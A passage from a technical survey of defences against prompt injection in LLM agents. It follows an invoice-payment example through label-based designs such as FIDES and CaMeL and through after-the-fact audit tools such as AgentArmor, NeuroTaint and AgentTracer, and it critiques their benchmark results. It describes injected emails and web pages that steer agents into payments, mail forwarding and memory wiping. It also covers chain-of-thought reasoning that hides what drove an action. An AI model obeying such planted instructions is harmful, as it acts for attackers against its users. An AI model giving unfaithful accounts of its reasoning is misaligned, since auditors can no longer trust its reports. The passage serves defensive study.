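where d₁ and d₂ are the probabilities of not finishing. With values of 10 and 20 per cent, for instance, the distributions can differ by at most 0.15. The allowance is there because a run that stops can reveal something by stopping, and a run that a policy check halts counts as unfinished.

Garby and colleagues checked the proofs by computer, and the theorems apply to the program that actually calls the model. They hold however the model uses its prompt and whatever an attacker can get it to write. They do assume that all tools and data sources are part of the program and that the probability of a response depends only on the conversation, so they don't cover a change of model during a run. The developer also has to label the sources correctly and put checks at the sinks.

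The theorem would not help an auditor show that the signature was irrelevant. It holds because a response gets the label of every item in its conversation, whether or not the model used that item. If the calculus labels a payment "trusted", no untrusted email affected it, but the payment in S3 would never get that label in the ordinary agent loop.

### Merging all the labels

The simplest default is to treat a model step's output as unconnected to its inputs, which is in effect what CodeQL and Semgrep do. With this default, an audit of the invoice run would find only the link from S4 to S5 through the note store. It would raise no false alarms but would miss every dependency that passes through the model.

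*Conservative merging* goes to the other extreme and gives the output of a model step the labels of everything the model was shown. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still describes this as the only assumption available so far and calls the movement of labels through language models an open problem. FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft, uses conservative merging as its basic rule. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that if the context contains messages with labels L₁ to Lₙ, the next call gets the combined label L₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Lₙ. The result of a tool step then combines the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool reads.

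In the invoice run, the user's request is trusted and the mailbox is not, which gives these labels:

| Step | Label of the call | Label of the result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 `read_email` | trusted | untrusted | the mailbox is untrusted |
| S2 `lookup_vendor` | untrusted | untrusted | the email is in the context |
| S3 `pay` | untrusted | untrusted | the email is in the context |
| S4 `save_note` | untrusted | untrusted | the note is stored with this label |
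| S5 `read_note` | trusted | untrusted | the new session starts clean, but the note does not |
| S6 `send_report` | untrusted | untrusted | the note is in the context |

After S1, every result is labelled untrusted, including the company's own vendor record. That record gets the label because a malicious email could have led the agent to look up the wrong vendor. A policy that allows payments only from a trusted context would block S3 in both the honest run and the forged one. If each step had its own label, the rule would link all 15 pairs of steps, and at least one of those links, from S1 to S2, is false.

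This spread of labels to data that did not depend on the labelled input is known as *label creep*. The error may be small at a single model call. In *Sightline*, Xu and colleagues studied call sites from 2,103 groups of related open-source repositories and found that between 12 and 14 per cent of the inputs did not reach the output. But those programs insert a few chosen values into a prompt written for them. An agent's context also contains everything left over from earlier steps, so the share of unused inputs is probably higher. Each wrongly labelled result also passes its label on to the next step.

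Even with this rule, FIDES does not guarantee noninterference. Costa and colleagues judged noninterference too restrictive because it would effectively forbid any publicly visible action once the agent might have read a secret. Their guarantee covers only explicit flows, so an outsider who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something from the agent's decisions. The proof also treats the model as a deterministic function.

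### Regenerating the output from fewer inputs

A less restrictive approach is to change the output so that it can be given a better label. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies the messages that influenced a response, regenerates the response from those messages alone, and gives the new response only their labels. According to Costa and colleagues, the new response is about as useful as the one produced from the full context.

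This would work well at S2, because the model can look up Orchard without the email, and a call generated from the user's request alone would be trusted. It would help less at S3, where the amount appears only in the email. The new label is also not fully justified if the messages were chosen by reading all of them, because a discarded email could still have affected which others were kept.

The method suits an agent that is still running, since the original call can be replaced before it takes effect. In an audit of a finished run, the original payment has already gone out. Generating a second payment call without the email would show that the agent could have made the payment without using the email, but not that it did.

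### Summarising only the recorded call

An auditor of a finished run only needs to know what happened in the one recorded model step, not a summary that holds for every possible email. Research on the boundary between natural and programming language uses the notion of *reach* for this. In *Sightline*'s wording, an input reaches the output of a recorded call if the output visibly reflects the input's content. The output may copy, reword, translate or summarise that content, or the content may determine a decision, selection, computed value, format or quantity in the output.

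Xu and colleagues built a classification of the ways in which this happens and called the resulting method PRISM. One dimension is how much of the input survives:

| Level | What survives | Example from the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | the wording | the amount 4,200 in the payment |
| 3 | the meaning | the same amount given as "a little over four thousand" |
| 2 | the main points | a long email cut down to one line |
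| 1 | a decision or a score | the status "approved", which leads to a payment |
| 0 | nothing | a signature that the model ignores |

The other dimension is the form of the output, which can be prose, structured data or something executable, such as a command. The researchers derived 15 labels from these two dimensions and added ten after looking at examples. Four of the 25 labels mean that the input did not reach the output, because the model ignored it, lacked the information or ability to use it, or refused the request. An input counts as reaching the output unless all its labels are among those four.

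To see whether the labels could be applied consistently, Xu and colleagues collected 8,119 input-output pairs from open-source Python programs. An automated agent inferred plausible input values from the code and ran the prompts, so the pairs do not come from observing the programs in use. Three language models then labeled every pair, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.72 on a sample of 200 pairs that two of the researchers also labeled. In 7 per cent of all pairs, the input did not reach the output.

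A further test of whether PRISM helps to find dangerous flows used 353 pairs of an input and a sink from 62 files. The sink might execute code or query a database. Three reviewers judged for each pair whether an attacker who controlled the input could get content through the model to the sink, and they answered yes for 110 pairs. The table gives the results for the best of four language models in each case. Precision is the share of reported flows that are real, recall is the share of real flows that the method reports, and F1 combines the two.

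| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every pair | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Ask a language model about the whole path | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| PRISM | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

The PRISM row corresponds to 7 misses and 39 false alarms, though the paper's discussion of errors gives 17 of each, which matches none of its reported results. It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the classification. PRISM uses the labels only to discard inputs that did not reach the output, and then asks a language model whether the program's code carries the output to the sink. The labels ruled out only 7 per cent of pairs in the larger collection, so the code analysis probably accounts for most of the improvement, but the paper doesn't report how well that analysis performs alone.

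The test also shows that summarising one call at a time can miss effects an input could have. Thirty of the 353 pairs were labelled "ignored", but the reviewers judged that an attacker could get through in four of those 30. Some of the four may be labelling mistakes. But the label describes one input value, whereas the reviewers considered any value an attacker might choose. An input that the model ignored once may matter when its content changes.

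For the Orchard payment, knowing reach would help an auditor less than they might hope. The payment visibly reflects both the copy of 7731 in the email and the one in the vendor record. Whoever assigns the labels also has to infer from the text that "approved" led to the payment, because nothing in the call shows it. The *Sightline* paper reports that labeling takes about 10,000 tokens and 13 seconds per input for each labeling model. With a hundred earlier results in the context, each labeling model would use about a million tokens for a single model step. *Sightline* itself estimates reach from the model's attention, which takes much less compute but requires access to the model's internals.

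### Keeping untrusted text away from the planning model

All these methods are meant to limit the consequences after the model has read the email. A developer can instead keep the email from the model that chooses the tool calls. In the *Dual LLM pattern*, proposed by the programmer Simon Willison, one model plans and requests tool calls without seeing any untrusted text, while a second, quarantined model reads that text but cannot call tools.

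FIDES combines the pattern with labels. When a tool result would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. In the invoice run, the email from S1 would go into a variable. The vendor record would be visible to the planner, because the context would still be trusted at that point. To get the amount, the planner would ask the quarantined model to extract a number from the email, and FIDES would put the answer in another variable. The payment call would then look something like this:

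`pay(amount=#query_llm_0, account="7731")`

This resembles the line of code that was missing from the ordinary agent's run. The planner can only have copied 7731 from the vendor record, because the email's text was never in its context. If the email were forged and the record held account 2286, the planner would pay 2286. The quarantined model is as opaque as any other, but the email is its only untrusted input, so merging labels there loses almost no precision. A policy could now require a trusted account number while accepting an untrusted amount.

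Some tasks require the planner to act on the content of the hidden text. FIDES can ask the quarantined model for an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, and the label records that form. A policy may then accept a yes-or-no answer because an attacker can influence only one bit. If a restricted answer isn't enough, the planner can open the variable, but its context becomes untrusted from then on.

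CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, moves further towards ordinary code. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy uses these records to allow or deny the call. Because the program exists before the untrusted data arrive, it can respond to those data only in ways the planning model already wrote into it.

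Implicit dependencies can be tracked again when there is a program to analyse. *SPA* (2026), another design that plans first, gives each step the combined label of its inputs and of the program's current position. If the program pays only when the status is "approved", the payment takes on the label of the status, as it would in Fenton's Data Mark Machine from the 1970s.

The old difficulties come back too. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes. In their example, a variable called `rich` keeps the value "true" when a secret bank balance is high, because the program skips the line that would have changed it. The variable now reveals the secret but still has a public label, so the agent may send an email that depends on it. The LLMbda calculus prevents this by stopping any program that would update public data based on a secret.

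### What the separation costs

Agents built this way complete fewer tasks when the policies are strict. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under attack. With GPT-5.2 as the model, it completed 32 of 48 attempts with policy checks off and 18 with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, turning the checks on reduced the number from 34 to 18. The sample is small, but the drop is similar for both models.

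Their own agent completed 36 of 48 attempts with GPT-5.2 and the checks always on, partly because its planner is allowed to *endorse* untrusted data (mark it as trusted) before seeing any of it. Without endorsement, the agent completed 30 attempts instead of 36 with one model and 26 instead of 31 with another.

Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs with endorsement. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay according to the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A false amount in the Orchard email would get through in the same way, because the user has asked the agent to pay whatever amount is on the invoice.

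Costa and colleagues measured the effect of hiding data in FIDES separately from the effect of its policies. With the policy checks off, FIDES completed 6.3 per cent fewer tasks than a basic agent. With the checks on, it completed 8 per cent more than a basic agent under the same checks when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more when both used o1, a model trained to reason at length. Hiding data therefore makes an agent slightly worse at its tasks but lets it complete more of them within the rules.

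Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to agents with labels. An unprotected agent would normally need a person to approve every consequential call, whereas an agent with labels needs approval only for calls that break a policy. They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed with no approvals at all. These are the results with the model o3-mini:

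| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|
| No labels, approval for every consequential call | 24.3% |
| Conservative merging only | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Prudentia extends FIDES. In FIDES, the planner isn't given the policies and discovers them only when a call fails. Prudentia gives the planner the policy for each tool and the label of its own context. It also requires the planner to justify opening a variable and to list the calls it intends to make afterwards. If the planner needs the text hidden in a variable, it can ask the user to endorse that text. For an email with ten tasks, the user makes one decision instead of ten.

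With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across the tasks it completed and FIDES needed 36.8, though Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 against 75.7 per cent). Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, a test with simulated websites, but the only legitimate tasks there were posting a comment and upvoting a post, which the agent can do without reading any hidden text. The counts assume that the user approves every request in a task that the agent completes.

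Once the user has endorsed the email, its contents count as trusted, and an auditor can no longer tell from the labels whether an account number came from the email or from the vendor record. The auditor can tell only if the trace records what the user endorsed and when.

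## How are dependencies rebuilt from the record of a run?

Most agents run the ordinary loop, in which no label or variable records where a value came from, so an auditor has to use the trace to infer the links that pass through model steps. Methods published in 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in what they accept as evidence for a link. The evidence may be another language model's reading of the trace, matching text, a prediction of what the agent would otherwise have done, or the agent's own written reasoning.

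### Asking a language model to draw the links

*AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds three graphs from an agent's trace, all of them used in program analysis. A *control-flow graph* shows the order in which a program's steps can run, and a *data-flow graph* shows where its values go. A *program dependency graph* combines the flow of data with the decisions that determine whether each step runs. The paper's tool, AgentArmor, checks each call before the agent makes it, but the graphs require only the trace up to that point, so an auditor could also build them after the run.

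AgentArmor starts with a control-flow graph that lists the prompts, thoughts, tool calls and results in order. It splits each tool call into one node for the tool's name and one for each argument, because different things may have led the agent to choose them. A language model then identifies the dependencies. For each call, it receives the standing instructions, the user's request, every earlier tool result and the thought that the agent wrote before the call. It lists the items that contributed to the call, with a rationale. AgentArmor records a link to the tool's name as a control dependency and a link to an argument as a data dependency.

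For the data-flow graph, AgentArmor leaves out the thoughts and adds details missing from the trace, using a registry of tool summaries similar to the table for the invoice tools. For example, the entry for `git_clone` shows that the call creates a local folder from a web address. The final dependency graph keeps the data links and control dependencies but drops the links that only show the order of steps.

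For the first session of the invoice run, a careful model should draw roughly these links:

| Node | Links from | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| S1, choice of `read_email` | user's request | control |
| S2, choice of `lookup_vendor` | user's request | control |
| S2, vendor name | user's request | data |
| S3, choice of `pay` | user's request, vendor record (S2) | control |
| S3, amount 4,200 | email (S1) | data |
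| S3, account 7731 | email (S1), vendor record (S2) or both | data |
| S4, choice of `save_note` | user's request, payment confirmation (S3) | control |
| S4, text of the note | user's request, email (S1), payment confirmation (S3) | data |

The graph has no link from S1 to S2, although conservative merging would add one. It also separates the vendor record's implicit effect on the choice of `pay` from its possible explicit effect on the account number. But the table doesn't show where 7731 came from. The language model has no better evidence than a human reader, so it can only pick the more plausible source or name both.

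Wang, Liu and colleagues considered several other ways to find the links, including the model's attention and the effect of removing parts of the context. They chose a language model because it could handle conditions ("if the flight is late, reschedule the pickup") and cases where the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a document. In their comparison, they rate this method as unable to withstand attacks designed to defeat it, but elsewhere in the paper they describe AgentArmor as insensitive to such attacks.

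### Finding a violation on the graph

AgentArmor gives each node a type with two parts. *Integrity* is how much the data can be trusted, and *confidentiality* is how secret it is. Each can be low, mid or high. The registry supplies the types of known data, and other nodes inherit theirs through the links. A node with several incoming links gets the lowest integrity and the highest confidentiality among them. AgentArmor then checks each node against the rules for its tool. It also checks that no link carries untrusted data into a trusted place or secret data into a public one.

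Suppose the company labels the user's request and the vendor records as high integrity, and email as low integrity. The policy already suggested for FIDES, which accepts an untrusted amount but not an untrusted account number, would stop the forged payment, because in that run 7731 appears only in the email. It would allow the genuine payment only if the language model had linked the account number to the vendor record alone. If the model had also linked it to the email, the number would get low integrity and the policy would block the genuine payment.

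The paper's worked example is easier. A user asks an agent to find emails from Alex, and one of the emails contains an instruction to send Alex 10 dollars. The agent tries to make the transfer. The model links the choice of the transfer tool, the recipient and the amount to the email, so all three have low integrity. AgentArmor stops the run because a rule for the transfer tool forbids this.

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested AgentArmor on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks. Without a defence, 41 per cent of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 73 per cent of the tasks when nobody attacked it. With AgentArmor, 3 per cent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 72 per cent of the tasks. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 48 per cent of the tasks. In a further test with GPT-4o and nine kinds of attack, AgentArmor caught 93 per cent of the attacks that would have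 succeeded and wrongly stopped 2 per cent of harmless runs. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it caught 85 per cent and wrongly stopped 8 per cent.

The drop in completed tasks is small only when there is no attack. AgentArmor ends the whole run when it finds a violation, which leaves the user's task unfinished. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 48 per cent of its tasks under attack.

AgentArmor caught only 40 per cent of successful "direct" attacks. In a typical failure, the user asks the agent to read a file called `landlord-notices.txt` and follow its instructions, which the attacker has written. The graph can correctly show that the user sent the agent to the file and that the file led to the call, but not whether the user would have wanted that instruction. AgentArmor has a setting that forbids this kind of delegation, which catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate tasks.

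None of these figures measures whether the links are correct. If the language model connects a malicious call to the wrong untrusted email, AgentArmor still blocks the call, and the block counts as a success in the test. An auditor who wants to know which email caused the call would get the wrong answer. Building the graph is also slow, taking about 70 per cent of AgentArmor's 20.9-second runtime.

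### Carrying labels across sessions

The invoice graph also has to extend to the second session, where the agent writes the monthly report. NeuroTaint, the tool by Cai and colleagues, keeps a graph across sessions. Each node is a tool step with its arguments, its session and the labels of any sources that may have reached it. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels next to the saved text. It writes the whole graph to disk at the end of the session and loads it when the next one starts.

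In the invoice run, S4 would store the note with a label for the email in S1. When S5 reads the note a week later, NeuroTaint restores the label but doesn't flag anything, because reading an old note is harmless in itself. At S6, which is a sink, it checks whether the email affected the report.

NeuroTaint does this analysis after the run, so it doesn't slow the agent down. But its recorder has to be in place from the start, and the memory tool must be able to store the labels. An auditor who receives someone else's old trace would still have to match the write in S4 to the read in S5.

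### Matching the text of two steps

At each sink, NeuroTaint compares the call's arguments with the text of every source whose label reached that sink. It applies four tests in order of increasing computation and stops at the first match.

| Test | What NeuroTaint compares | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Planted marker | a unique random string that it added to the source's result | the string appears in the later call |
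| Common subsequence | characters or words that occur in both texts in the same order | 0.15 of the shorter text |
| Meaning | numerical representations of the two texts, called embeddings | similarity of 0.60, or 0.85 for text from memory |
| Chunk by chunk | the embedding of each group of sentences in the source | similarity of 0.60 for a chunk, with a coverage score of 0.10 |

The second test computes the score

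σ = |LCS(source, argument)| / min(|source|, |argument|),

where LCS is the longest common subsequence and the bars denote length. It should catch an email address that the agent copied while dropping the surrounding text. The third test is for paraphrases, such as "a little over four thousand" for 4,200. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The last test deals with long pages. If one paragraph of a web page tells the agent to copy its emails to an attacker, a comparison with the whole page may miss it because the rest of the page concerns something else.

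A planted marker is very strong evidence of a dependency if it appears, but it will often be absent. If a model pays 4,200 to account 7731, neither the amount nor the account number would normally contain a random string. NeuroTaint adds the marker to the end of the source text, so the marker is lost if the harness cuts off the end of a long result. Cai and colleagues claim that this position helps the marker survive such cuts, but it seems to make the marker less likely to survive them.

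The subsequence test has the opposite problem with short values. A subsequence may have gaps, so a page contains 7731 if a 7, another 7, a 3 and a 1 appear anywhere in that order. A page with 100 random digits in its dates, prices and phone numbers has about a 99 per cent chance of containing it. The threshold of 0.15 makes the problem worse, because one shared character gives a four-character argument a score of 0.25. In the run with the forged email, a correct payment to account 2286 would therefore match the email if the email contained a single 2, as the amount 4,200 does.

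This calculation assumes that NeuroTaint counts characters, which the paper doesn't specify. One of the paper's examples refers to contiguous overlap, so the software may instead look for an unbroken run of text. Counting whole words would remove the accidental match with 2286. For the genuine invoice, neither method would distinguish the email from the vendor record, because 7731 appears in full in both and each would get the maximum score of 1.

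Comparing meanings is unlikely to help with an account number, which has no meaning to paraphrase. It also produces false alarms when two texts are about the same subject. The reports for March and April will resemble each other, and so will most emails about Orchard's invoices, whether or not the agent used one to write another. Matching text shows that a result could have supplied the content of a later call, but it is good evidence of a dependency only if the content is distinctive and no other source contains it.

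### Predicting what the agent would have done

If none of the four tests finds a match, NeuroTaint looks for an implicit dependency. It copies the agent's history and, in the copy, replaces the source's result with a neutral placeholder such as "No relevant information found". It then uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the model judges that it would not, NeuroTaint reports an implicit dependency.

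In one of the paper's examples, an email contains a "policy update" with an instruction to forward all mail to an outside address. The agent later forwards a customer's message there. The message shares no text with the policy email, but the model predicts that the agent would not have forwarded it without that email.

The answer is a prediction and may be wrong. One passage in the paper describes this step as querying the agent again, but the published prompt instructs a model to predict what the agent would do, and nobody reruns the agent. The model also outputs a confidence estimate, which Cai and colleagues warn is not a calibrated probability. Predictions are probably most reliable for blatant attacks, since few agents would send a customer's mail to a stranger unprompted, and less reliable when the agent could reasonably have chosen either action.

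The order of the tests can also hide a dependency. If an auditor counts the vendor record as a source, the text tests find a match because the record and the payment share the number 7731. NeuroTaint then never checks whether the status "approved" led to the payment. This is another reason to check each field separately.

NeuroTaint replaces one source at a time, so if two emails contain the same malicious instruction, it can miss both. Deleting one copy of 7731 does not show where the account number came from for the same reason.

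### How well NeuroTaint does on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues found no existing benchmark for dependencies between sources and sinks, so they built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, content from the source is supposed to reach or influence the sink. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent and counted a dependency as reported if NeuroTaint found it in at least three runs.

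NeuroTaint achieved a precision of 0.921, a recall of 0.935 and an F1 of 0.928. It missed 13 of the 200 dependencies and raised 16 false alarms:

| Type of scenario | Number | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Planted marker reaches the sink | 15 | no misses |
| Copied or nearly copied text | 45 | no misses |
| Reworded text, including links between sessions | 85 | 10 misses |
| Small part of a long source | 15 | no misses |
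| Implicit dependency | 40 | 3 misses |
| Source and sink present but unconnected | 140 | 1 false alarm |
| Clean run | 40 | no false alarms |
| Source and sink on the same topic but unconnected | 14 | 14 false alarms |
| Content the model could have known already | 6 | 1 false alarm |

Seven of the ten misses with reworded text came from scenarios where the agent paraphrased the content several times. Only two of the 30 links between sessions or agents were missing, which suggests storing the labels works well when the recorder is in place.

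NeuroTaint wrongly reported a dependency in all 14 scenarios where the source and sink concerned the same topic but were not connected. Such cases may be common in a company's accounts department, where every email and report is about invoices. If they had made up half of the scenarios without a dependency, and the error rates had stayed the same, NeuroTaint's precision would have fallen from 92 to about 65 per cent. However, 14 scenarios are too few to give a reliable error rate.

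FIDES, which had an F1 of 0.522, is a weak baseline. A program that reported a dependency in every scenario would have an F1 of 0.667, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. The FIDES baseline reported nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests that it wasn't working properly there. FIDES is also designed to block forbidden flows, not to detect which permitted flows occurred.

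Two of the researchers checked all 400 scenario designs and a selection of traces before calculating any results. But they classified each scenario by the flow it was meant to produce, and the agent didn't always produce that flow. NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.521 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the agent and to 0.547 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cai and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the stronger models refusing to carry out the attack. When a model refuses, there is no dependency to find, but the benchmark still counts a miss. It may also count a success when NeuroTaint reports a link that never occurred.

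The paper gives a stricter similarity threshold of 0.95 for "safe-control policies" without explaining the term. If it refers to the benchmark's control scenarios, NeuroTaint used a higher threshold in the cases where any report would be a false alarm, and the measured precision would be too high. But F1 changed little when the researchers varied the main thresholds one at a time.

In another test, a second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed NeuroTaint's 203 reports and decided whether each one described an unsafe action. It rejected all 16 false alarms but only 8 of the 187 real dependencies. A second review therefore seems useful, but the model had help from its instructions, which listed topical overlap as a likely reason for a harmless report and required it to treat test markers as sensitive data.

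The scenarios in TaintBench appear to be short. The questions about implicit dependencies averaged 457 tokens, so the results give little indication of how well the predictions would work in a long coding session.

### Using the agent's written reasoning

Some attacks consist of steps that share no data. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to download a software release from a website and upload it to GitHub. Between the steps of this task, the agent follows instructions hidden in the web page. It registers the attacker's access key, fetches the received emails, verifies the GitHub account and clears its own working memory. The calls that fetch the emails and clear the memory have no arguments, so they contain no text to match.

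AgentTracer links such steps through the reasoning the agent wrote before each call. The auditor starts from a suspicious event, such as the cleared memory, and AgentTracer selects the part of the log between that event and the user's preceding request. A language model reads each piece of reasoning and extracts the items the agent gave as its grounds, the action it intended and the result it expected. If the agent wrote "the release page says I must register this key first", the grounds are the release page, the action is registering a key and the expected result is the registered key. AgentTracer keeps the link only if the log contains a successful call that matches the action. A later decision that mentions the key extends the chain.

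AgentTracer then separates the attacker's steps from the user's. It expands the user's request into a list of permitted actions, targets and conditions, using a knowledge base of common operations. Sending a file, for example, may require finding and reading it first. AgentTracer marks every link that falls outside the list and follows the marked links back from the suspicious event. If they lead to an external source, such as a web page, it reports that source and the steps in between as the attack.

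The researchers tested this on 600 logs of successful attacks from two collections. They mixed the logs with five months of ordinary activity, which contained 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls. AgentTracer identified the step where the malicious text entered in 94 per cent of cases. It found 90 per cent of the attack's tool calls, and 94 per cent of the calls it reported belonged to the attack. Yao and colleagues also compared it with other methods on 100 attacks:

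| Method | Correct entry point | Attack calls found | Reported calls that belong to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, reading the logs directly | 70% | 46% | 51% |
| NeuroTaint | 40% | 48% | 91% |
| AgentArmor | 76% | 94% | 54% |
| AgentTracer | 94% | 88% | 93% |

The comparison tests how well each method reconstructs attacks, which is what AgentTracer was designed to do. The correct answer leaves out legitimate steps even if the attack depended on them, so some of the extra calls that AgentArmor reported may be real dependencies. NeuroTaint looks for links between sources and sinks, so it was likely to leave out steps that are neither. The researchers had to reimplement any method whose complete code wasn't available, and the original versions might have done better.

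The reasoning appears to contain useful information. When Yao and colleagues replaced the links with simple ones between neighbouring calls, the share of attack calls that AgentTracer found fell from 90 to 59 per cent, and the share of correct entry points from 91 to 74 per cent. They expect a similar loss for agents whose reasoning is unavailable.

In 100 logs without an attack, AgentTracer also wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate links (3.5 per cent) as outside the user's request. It might miss the forged Orchard email. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, AgentTracer allows the file to supply the payee and the amount. By the same reasoning, an invoice email could supply the attacker's account number without AgentTracer marking any link.

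### Whether written reasoning is good evidence

AgentTracer's check against the log confirms that the agent carried out the action it described, but not that it acted for the reason it gave. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what led to the model's output.

Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a hint in a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which models mentioned the hints they had used in fewer than 20 per cent of cases. If the same were true of tool results, a method that relied on the reasoning alone would miss most dependencies. AgentTracer's results are much better, perhaps because an agent that follows a planted instruction often has to mention it to plan its next steps, whereas a model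 can use a hint to answer a question without such planning.

There is probably no single faithfulness rate that an auditor could apply to all agents. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier findings that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning, and that reasoning is often unfaithful even without planted hints. Faithfulness can also depend on where a cue appears and how the model receives it, according to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026). An agent might therefore be more open about an instruction in the user's request than about the same instruction in a tool result, or the other way round.

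*Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that agents' plans and stated reasons for using a tool may also be plausible justifications after the fact rather than causes of what the agent did. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that a malicious prompt can lead an agent to the attacker's chosen conclusion through reasoning that looks coherent. An auditor who used that reasoning as a log would record a misleading account of why the agent acted.

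*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information from the prompt reaches the answer through the written reasoning, and unfaithful when some of it can bypass that reasoning. In the invoice run, the agent might write "Orchard is approved, so I will pay the invoice" and then copy the account number straight from the email. That sentence could be true and still omit the most important dependency, which is on the email. The paper therefore distinguishes whether the reasoning contains enough information to produce the answer from whether the model actually used it. An auditor can judge the first by reading the reasoning, but the second requires an experiment or access to the model's internals.

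An agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), may be useful even when it is unfaithful. Deng and Von Arx of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued this in a 2025 post, *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. An auditor can treat the mention of a source as a reason to investigate it, but can infer little if a source isn't mentioned. If the agent in the forged run claimed to have taken 7731 from the vendor record, the auditor could refute this immediately, because the record contains 2286. In the genuine run, the same claim would be consistent with the trace but could still be false.

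An auditor can at least record the evidence behind each link. The survey by Wang and colleagues distinguishes links that the software logged, links that a person or model inferred later, and links that the agent itself declared. In the invoice run, the software can log the link through the note store if the store tracks versions. The link from the email to the amount is inferred from matching text. The link from the status to the payment is declared if the only evidence for it is a sentence in the agent's reasoning. Wang and colleagues advise against giving one accuracy figure for a graph that mixes these kinds, since a high score on the logged links could hide poor results on those that pass through the model.

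## What can the model's internals show about which inputs it used?

An auditor who has the model's weights can look for evidence that a trace does not contain. They can feed the recorded context and tool call back through the model to recover its *activations*, the intermediate numbers from which it computed each token of the call. If the model is openly published, they can do this months after the run. Whatever linked the email to the payment inside the model step before S3 must have passed through these activations. There are too many to inspect one by one, so researchers have looked for quantities that indicate which inputs the model used.

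### How attention carries information

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates these lists layer by layer. Each layer contains several *attention heads*. When a head updates position t, it gives each position i ≤ t a weight aₜᵢ between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1, and the head passes on the mixture Σ aₜᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the information it takes from position i. For example, if a head gives the digits 7731 in the email a total weight of 0.6 just as the model is about to write the account number, those digits make up 60 per cent of the mixture. All the other operations in a layer work on one position at a time, so the email can affect the payment call only through attention.

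### How Sightline summarises a recorded call

Sightline, a tool built by Xu and colleagues, uses these weights to estimate which inputs have their content visibly reflected in the output of a recorded call. They designed it for programs that insert values into a prompt, but an auditor can also treat an agent's earlier tool results as inputs.

Sightline runs the model once over the recorded prompt and output. The model generates nothing new, because at each position it receives the next token from the record. For every head and every input, Sightline then measures how much attention the head gives to that input while the model is predicting the output. If the input occupies the set of positions S, this *reading* at position t is

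mₜ(S) = Σ aₜᵢ, summed over all i in S.

For each input, Sightline keeps three figures per head: the average reading over the whole output, the highest reading at any position, and the input's share of everything the head reads from the prompt. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, has 36 layers of 32 heads, so Sightline keeps 3,456 figures per input.

A logistic regression classifier combines these figures into one score, which is essentially a weighted sum. It learns the weights from calls whose links are already labelled. Sightline reports an input as linked to the output only if its score reaches a threshold. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt contains a query and a delimiter, and the model returns a short decision. The heads read both inputs, but only the query affects the decision. The classifier gives the query a score of +5.7 and the delimiter −6.7.

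### Reading an input without using it

The mathematical case for measuring attention starts with a single head. Let hₛ be the numbers that the head reads at an earlier position s, and let oₜ be what it passes on to a later position t. Xu and colleagues prove that

‖∂oₜ/∂hₛ‖ ≤ aₜₛ · cₜₛ.

The left side measures how strongly a tiny change at s can affect what the head passes to t. The factor cₜₛ depends on the head and the text. If the attention weight aₜₛ is zero, the effect is zero. Applying this bound layer by layer shows that, to first order, an input cannot affect a later position anywhere in the model unless a chain of nonzero attention weights connects them.

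"To first order" means that the theorem covers only very small changes to the numbers that represent the input, so it does not cover a change as large as replacing "approved" with "suspended". The theorem also rarely rules out a link by itself, because attention weights are seldom exactly zero. It also assumes that attention is the only route between positions, which is false for hybrid models, where some layers carry information forward in another way.

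A second result shows that a model can attend heavily to an input without using it. A head can give almost all its attention weight to an input and still pass on nothing, because the matrix that converts the input may turn it into zeros. If the head does pass something on, another head can cancel it. A model may therefore attend heavily to an email signature that has no effect on the payment.

Faint reading, on the other hand, does not prove that an input was irrelevant. Xu and colleagues construct a head whose attention to an input depends on the input's own value u, so that its weight is

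a = 1 / (1 + e^(−20u)).

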